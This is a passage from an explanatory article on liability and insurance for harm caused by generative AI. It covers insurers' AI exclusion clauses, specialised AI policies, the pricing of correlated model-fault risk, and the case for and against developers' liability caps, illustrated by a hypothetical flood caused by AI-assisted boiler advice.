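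These figures count filings, and one insurer can make dozens for different states and types of policy. A filing lets the insurer add the exclusion but does not show how many customers have it. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until customers renewed their policies.

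### How much AI is too much?

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and the forms set no minimum for how large a part the AI must have played. The contractor's engineer might set the boiler pressure himself but rely on a calculation he did with a chatbot's help. Trades Coverage's head of research thinks an exclusion could bar a later claim if AI was used for one estimate or design decision, even if people did the rest of the job.

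Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a Berkley exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, a contractor that used no AI itself could lose its cover because a supplier had used AI to write a manual. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton, another insurer, excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

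Courts may not read the clauses so broadly. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* notes that courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may still have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI-related and other allegations. If the building's owner also alleged that the contractor had fitted a weak pipe, the insurer might have to cover defense costs even if it didn't have to pay for the flood damage.

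The ISO forms matter less for purely financial losses, which general liability insurance mostly does not cover anyway. A business that gives bad advice depends on errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too. Many other policies still do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurers and customers may dispute which policy should cover a loss.

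### Who finally pays for the flood

The table assumes that the contractor recovers the most the cap allows and that its policy has a high enough limit and no deductible. In the third row, the building's owner is the contractor's only creditor and does not sue the developer. The last row replaces the flood loss with a copyright judgment for the same amount.

| Situation | Developer | Insurer | Contractor | Victim |
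|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the flood | $60,000 | $1.94 million | $0 | $0 |
| The policy excludes generative AI | $60,000 | $0 | $1.94 million | $0 |
| The policy excludes generative AI and the contractor has only $500,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $1.44 million |
| The developer's copyright promise covers the loss | $2 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first row, the insurer cannot pass more of the loss to the developer because an insurer that pays a claim takes over its customer's rights, and the cap limits those rights.

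### Insurance made for AI

The contractor could try to replace the missing cover. Testudo, which sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, designed one for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. According to Independent Agent, it covers injuries, property damage and outsiders' financial losses from wrong output, as well as defamation, copyright claims and leaks of protected information. Munich Re, a large German insurer, and Armilla, another seller of Lloyd's policies, have also introduced cover for generative AI.

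Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it generally covers only claims that victims make while it is in force. If the contractor let the policy lapse in March and the building's owner sued in June, the contractor would have no cover. Testudo also will not insure AI developers, or companies that customise a foundation model to make their own system. The contractor would probably qualify if it rented a finished agent, but perhaps not if it adapted a foundation model itself.

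Testudo advertises that it does not require time-consuming audits. That makes its policy easier to buy but leaves the insurer little basis for charging careful customers less.

Rosanes found in the article on contractors that in August 2026 no "admitted" insurance product filled the gap left by the exclusions. States fully regulate admitted insurers, and a state fund usually pays customers' claims if the insurer fails. Lloyd's policies for American businesses generally lack that backing. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers began to exclude hacking from general policies.

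Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks the industry can handle AI as it has handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Chubb has also filed to exclude AI risks. The two positions are consistent if Chubb means to price AI separately later, as insurers did with hacking. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told Saini that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He wants a more nuanced approach.

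### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers have few past claims on which to base a price. Suppose an insurer covers 200 AI agents for a year, and each has a 1% chance of a claim. The insurer would expect two claims but could easily see none or five, which would suggest a risk anywhere from zero to 2.5%. By the time it had ten years of data, its customers would be using quite different models.

A fault that causes many claims at once is a harder problem. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods, so that one error produces thousands of identical claims. (Courts will have to decide questions such as whether a system that only passes or rejects goods counts as *generative* AI.) The danger is greater when thousands of businesses use the same model.

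Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. If their errors are independent, about ten businesses will claim each year, and the number will exceed 18 less than once in a hundred years. If all the risk comes from one fault in a model they share, all 1,000 will claim in one year out of 100, and none will claim in the other 99. Assume that each dollar of reserves above average claims costs the insurer eight cents a year.

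| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Money needed for a 1-in-100 year | $1.8 million | $100 million |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $64,000 | $7.92 million |
| Premium per business, before other costs | $1,064 | $8,920 |

Each business loses an average of $1,000 a year in both columns, so few would pay $8,920 for cover. Real risks fall between the two columns, since a faulty update might ruin boiler advice but leave translations unharmed. An insurer can also cover customers who use different developers, or limit its total payout for any one fault. Testudo refuses to insure developers, but this helps less than it seems to, because its customers may all use the same few models.

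Shared faults also help explain why developers cap their liability. If one update caused 1,000 customers to lose $2 million each, a developer without a cap could owe $2 billion. With the cap in the example, it would owe $60 million.

### The case for leaving it to contract

Anthropic's terms call the limits on liability "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that the customer pays less because it keeps most of the risk. If the contractor's agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 million flood, the expected loss is $20,000. A developer that accepted this liability would have to charge about $80,000 a year instead of $60,000.

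The contractor may be able to manage the risk for less. Suppose one of its engineers could review unusual pressure settings for $4,000 a year and catch 80% of the dangerous ones. The review and the remaining expected loss would together cost $8,000, so the contractor would be better off keeping the risk in exchange for the lower price.

The developer also knows much less about what an error would cost. Another customer might pay it $60,000 a year to write birthday cards, where an error is very unlikely to cause a flood. If the developer accepted full liability without being able to tell the two customers apart, it would have to charge each about $10,000 more. The card company would then subsidise the contractor's risk, and the contractor would have less reason to employ the engineer.

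### The case against

This argument assumes that the customer could have chosen differently. A bank that spends millions on AI may negotiate a higher cap, but a heating contractor that clicks "I agree" cannot. Changing suppliers would not help much either, since 88% of vendors cap their liability. Consumers rarely read the terms, so their willingness to pay is poor evidence that they accepted the risk.

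Caps also weaken the developer's reason to improve its model. Suppose 1,000 businesses face the contractor's 1% risk and none has a cheap way to catch the errors. The developer could halve the risk by spending $5 million a year, which would prevent an average of five losses totaling $10 million. With a $60,000 cap, it would save only $300,000 in damages, so it wouldn't spend the money. The cap would have to exceed $1 million per customer, about 17 times the yearly fee, for damages alone to justify the spending.

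Each customer would gain by paying $5,000 more for the better model, which would cut the customer's expected losses by $10,000. But, as with the shopping app, customers will pay more only if they can tell that the model is better. A developer could reassure them by offering a higher liability cap, which costs a reliable developer less than an unreliable one. The copyright promises of 2023 suggest that developers will compete this way if enough large customers ask them to.

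Competition over liability caps does not directly help the building's owner, who had no say in the contract or the choice of insurer. If the contractor cannot pay, the owner bears most of the loss unless he can prove a case against the developer. A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance, as Weil proposes for developers of the most dangerous models, but this would protect the owner only if insurers also had to drop their AI exclusions.
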